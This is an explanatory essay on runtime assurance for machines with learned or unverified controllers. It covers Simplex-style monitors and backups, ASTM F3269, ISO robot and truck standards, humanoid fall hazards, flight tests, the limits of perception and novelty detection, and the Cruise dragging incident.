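Those three quantities have to stay within tested limits. If the planner learns to drive at 3 m/s to deliver more pallets, the stopping distance rises to 3.15 metres, so the circuit also has to cap the speed. If a heavy load halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.6 metres to stop even at its old speed. Engineers therefore test the brakes with the heaviest permitted load on the most slippery permitted floor.

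The calculation also assumes that the obstacle stands still. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces a fuller formula from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robot arms that work near people. This formula adds the distance the person covers while the robot stops, and allowances for measurement errors. A person walking towards the factory robot at 1.6 m/s would cover about 2.1 metres in the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to stop. Adding this distance and 0.3 metres for errors brings the total to 4 metres.

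### Monitor, switch and backup

Engineers have used this kind of design since the 1990s under the name *Simplex*. A Simplex system pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup, and switches to the backup when danger is near. The American standards body ASTM turned the idea into numbered requirements for drones in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. The standard uses the term "complex function" for anything that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network or a computer from the car industry. The designer has to assure four parts around the complex function, to a level that depends on the hazard.

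| Part | Job on the factory robot | What the designer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the other parts use it | It catches invalid or inconsistent data, such as wheels that turn while the measured position stays the same |
| Safety monitor | Compares the distance ahead with the stopping distance | It detects every approach to the limit early enough |
| Switch | Connects either the planner or the brakes | Exactly one of them is in control at any moment, and only the monitor can change which |
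| Recovery function | Brakes | It is ready whenever the monitor selects it, and it keeps the robot within its limits |

ASTM distinguishes two limits. The *predefined bounds* are the edge of safety, which the robot crosses if it touches something. The *trigger threshold* lies inside them, at 1.6 metres plus the margin, and is where recovery has to begin. A robot that crosses the threshold and brakes is working as intended, but if it crosses the bounds, the runtime assurance has failed.

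The gap between the two limits has to cover every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. If new scanner software adds a tenth of a second of delay, the robot travels another 0.2 metres before it brakes, and a threshold of 1.7 metres is no longer enough. A change to the monitor therefore needs full verification, which a change to the planner can avoid.

A longer threshold also makes the robot stop for people who are in no danger. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing "chattering", which is rapid switching between the two controllers. To prevent chattering, the robot might brake at 1.8 metres and start again only when the path is clear for 2.5 metres.

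The protection covers only conditions in which a monitor can detect the trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. Suppose the scanner works on any floor but not in thick dust, and engineers have verified the brakes only on dry floors. The protection then covers only dry floors without thick dust, and the designer must ensure that nobody uses the system elsewhere. In a car, these conditions would become part of the operational design domain.

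ASTM says one benefit of the design is that the complex function can be upgraded after certification with little change to the certificate. The same reasoning would allow the function to learn in service, because the evidence concerns the scanner, switch and brakes, which don't learn. This is a good reply to the argument that a fixed approval can't cover a learning system, at least for dangers that the limit covers.

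Regulators still have to accept the standard. When ASTM wrote it, no accepted guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the revision in their paper *ASTM F3269*. One of them is an FAA engineer, but that does not mean the agency has accepted the standard.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches to the backup. One puts most of the verification work on the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, as F3269 does. The other assumes nothing about the backup and checks its plans while the system runs.

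*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. On the factory robot, the computer might check each command from the planner before carrying it out, predicting where the robot will be a tenth of a second later and whether the backup's plan would stop it safely from there. If so, the computer would store the plan and allow the command. If not, it would reject the command and follow the last stored plan.

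The robot always has a checked plan to fall back on, so even an unverified neural network can serve as the backup. A poor backup makes the robot stop more often but doesn't make it unsafe. Mehmood and colleagues proved the design safe, and in simulation their neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite sometimes giving unsafe commands. The proof relies on accurate predictions, so engineers must verify the model of the vehicle and its surroundings instead of the backup.

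### How industrial standards use fixed limits

Machinery standards come in three types, according to *Towards safety4.0*. Type A covers general principles, type B covers one aspect of safety across many machines, and type C covers one kind of machine. ISO 13849, a type B standard, deals with the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions. It grades these parts from performance level a to level e, the strictest. Level d corresponds to a rate between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 10 million hours.

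ISO 3691-4 is the type C standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include the factory robot. ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023) has clauses on braking, overspeed detection and detecting people in the truck's path, and includes tests for detecting people. It defines a *virtual bumper* as a non-contact sensor that signals the truck to stop, slow down or change its path. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a certifier, explains that the hazards listed in the standard determine the performance level of each safety function. A new edition is in draft (ISO, *Industrial trucks*, 2026).

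The main standard for robot arms is ISO 10218, which was revised in February 2025. The revised standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists functions that limit the robot's speed, stopping time and stopping distance, and has an annex on measuring stopping time and distance. It absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is safe near people when fitted with a soft gripper may not be safe when fitted with a knife.

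The automation company KEBA reports in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* that one way for safety functions to meet the minimum is to have a rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 260 years of continuous running. The consultancy IBF Solutions says that very weak robots usually need only level b.

These grades apply to the safety functions, so a maker can usually replace a planner that has no safety function without regrading the brakes. But a planner can respect every limit and still raise the risk. If the factory robot learns to cut close to the ends of racks and a person steps out 1 metre ahead, it would still be moving at about 1.5 m/s when it hit them. One remedy is another fixed limit, such as a cap of 1.4 m/s near the racks, because the robot can stop from that speed in about 0.9 metres.

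### Robots that fall when the power goes off

For a wheeled robot, the simplest reliable backup is to cut the power and let spring-loaded brakes hold the wheels. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot creates a new hazard, because the robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), an IEEE study group report, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright without active balancing. The average humanoid in its survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. The tip of a rigid pole that tall, toppling from upright, hits the ground at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). A robot with limp joints would crumple and land more slowly, but it could still trap a toddler.

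Makers of humanoid robots are looking for safer ways for them to fail. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes a 176-pound (80 kg) model from the German company Neura. Neura's founder says that after a fault the robot tries to recover its balance, and collapses onto itself if it can't. Such a collapse needs power, sensors and several joints to work after something has already failed. Engineers would have to verify that they do, and if the balance controller is a trained network, the backup may depend on the learned part. For now a physical barrier is easier to justify, and Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

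Existing standards leave a gap that ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill. BSI notes that ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, with any number of legs or wheels.

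ISO approved the project in May 2025, and the text had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish around May 2028. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid that helps an elderly person out of bed. A second part, on integrating the robots into particular applications, will follow.

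China may have binding rules sooner. On 3 December 2026 its industry ministry opened a week-long consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including mechanical and electrical safety for humanoid robots (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The ministry is still asking whether to write these standards, so they impose no requirements yet.

### Flight tests

The runtime assurance system with the best service record has no learned part. It is installed on US Air Force F-16s, and when it detects an imminent crash into the ground, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. ASTM uses it as an example in which the pilot is the unassured function, since a pilot can become disoriented or pass out. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. Runtime assurance suits this task well because the terrain is mapped and does not move.

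NASA's modified F-15 learned in flight. A conventional controller calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, and a neural network added corrections based on the difference between that and the actual response. To test the system, engineers used software to freeze one of the stabilators, the movable surfaces of the tailplane, and asked pilots to fly in formation at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet.

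John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that the aircraft's pitch response generally improved when the network was adapting, but pilots tended to get into a rolling oscillation in which they and the controls kept overcorrecting. NASA later flew a revised adaptive controller that performed significantly better with failed control surfaces.

The tests were acceptable because the pilot could switch off the experimental controller and return to the aircraft's normal one. But the frozen stabilator was simulated, so switching off the experiment also removed the fault. After real damage, the normal controller might be unable to control the aircraft, so runtime assurance gives the least protection when learning in flight is most useful.

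The Air Force and the research agency DARPA tested AI pilots on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023 the team flew it 21 times, eventually in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The AI pilots had learned in simulation, and engineers revised them on the ground between flights. DARPA reported changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 5,000 per flight. Lines of code are a poor measure of how much a retrained network's behaviour changed, but the software was revised far faster than in normal certification.

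Safety pilots on board could take over at any time, and the aircraft's own systems would disconnect the agent if it exceeded set limits. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles per hour. They would cover that distance in just over a second, so automatic limits matter more than a pilot's reactions. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Twenty-one flights without an accident are good evidence that the arrangement is a practical way to test changing software, but weak evidence about the accident rate, since they are consistent with a rate of up to about 13% per flight.

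### What the monitor cannot see

The factory robot's monitor can stop the robot for every solid object without identifying it, because such stops are acceptable in a factory. A car at 50 km/h can't brake hard for every plastic bag, so its monitor must distinguish the objects that matter. If it relies on a learned detector to list those objects, it can correctly calculate the distance to each one and still let the car drive on when the detector has missed a child.

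The input manager would probably not catch this error. It can reject a distance of minus 3 metres or a pedestrian moving at 200 km/h, but an empty list is also what it receives when the road is empty.

A second detector that works differently can help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, notes that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces shared failures. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one child in 1,000. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss about one child in a million. If the laser also misses a tenth of the children the camera misses, perhaps because they are behind a hedge, both miss one in 10,000. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how often the detectors fail together, which engineers have to measure.

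Safety functions are also starting to use learned perception. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses deep learning to locate people near a robot arm, so that the arm can speed up when everyone is far enough away, which saves time compared with a constant slow speed. But if the network fails to detect a hand, the arm may speed up beside it, so the safety claim again depends on the learned part.

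### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor could also check whether an image resembles the training data and slow the car down if it doesn't. Bloomfield and colleagues include an "environmental guard" in their argument template for monitors, along with guards for the system's health and its behaviour.

Researchers usually set such an alarm to accept 95% of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones get through. In 2024, Kai Xu and colleagues tested a leading method on a standard collection of photographs. It let through about 17% of the unfamiliar images that were very different from the training data and about 60% of those that were fairly similar to it. The second figure is probably more relevant to driving, since a child in a dinosaur costume has a lot in common with ordinary pedestrians.

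If every child a detector missed appeared in an unfamiliar image of this kind, the alarm would catch about 40% of the misses, reducing them from 10 in 10,000 to 6. False alarms are also a problem, because with a camera that takes ten images a second, the alarm would reject a familiar image about every two seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help only partly, because successive images are so alike.

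In 2025, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that these methods have no simple fix. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has features that distinguish the two. The network's confidence reflects which known category fits better, and may indicate little about whether either fits at all. Such alarms are useful for choosing images for retraining or for triggering a mild response such as slowing down, but they are too unreliable to support a safety claim on their own.

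### When the backup is dangerous

Stopping is safe for the factory robot, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash. At 100 km/h, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of about 42 metres to stop behind a car that brakes equally hard, and many drivers leave less. Braking hard on a false alarm therefore risks a crash, so a more sensitive monitor can make the car more dangerous overall.

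F3269 allows several recovery functions and suggests choosing the one with the least risky outcome. A car might slow down, pull over or stop in its lane. Choosing well requires information about the car's surroundings, but the fault that triggered the recovery may be in the perception system that provides it.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise then recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after some kinds of collision. Staying still would have been right on that street, but it could be fatal on a railway crossing.
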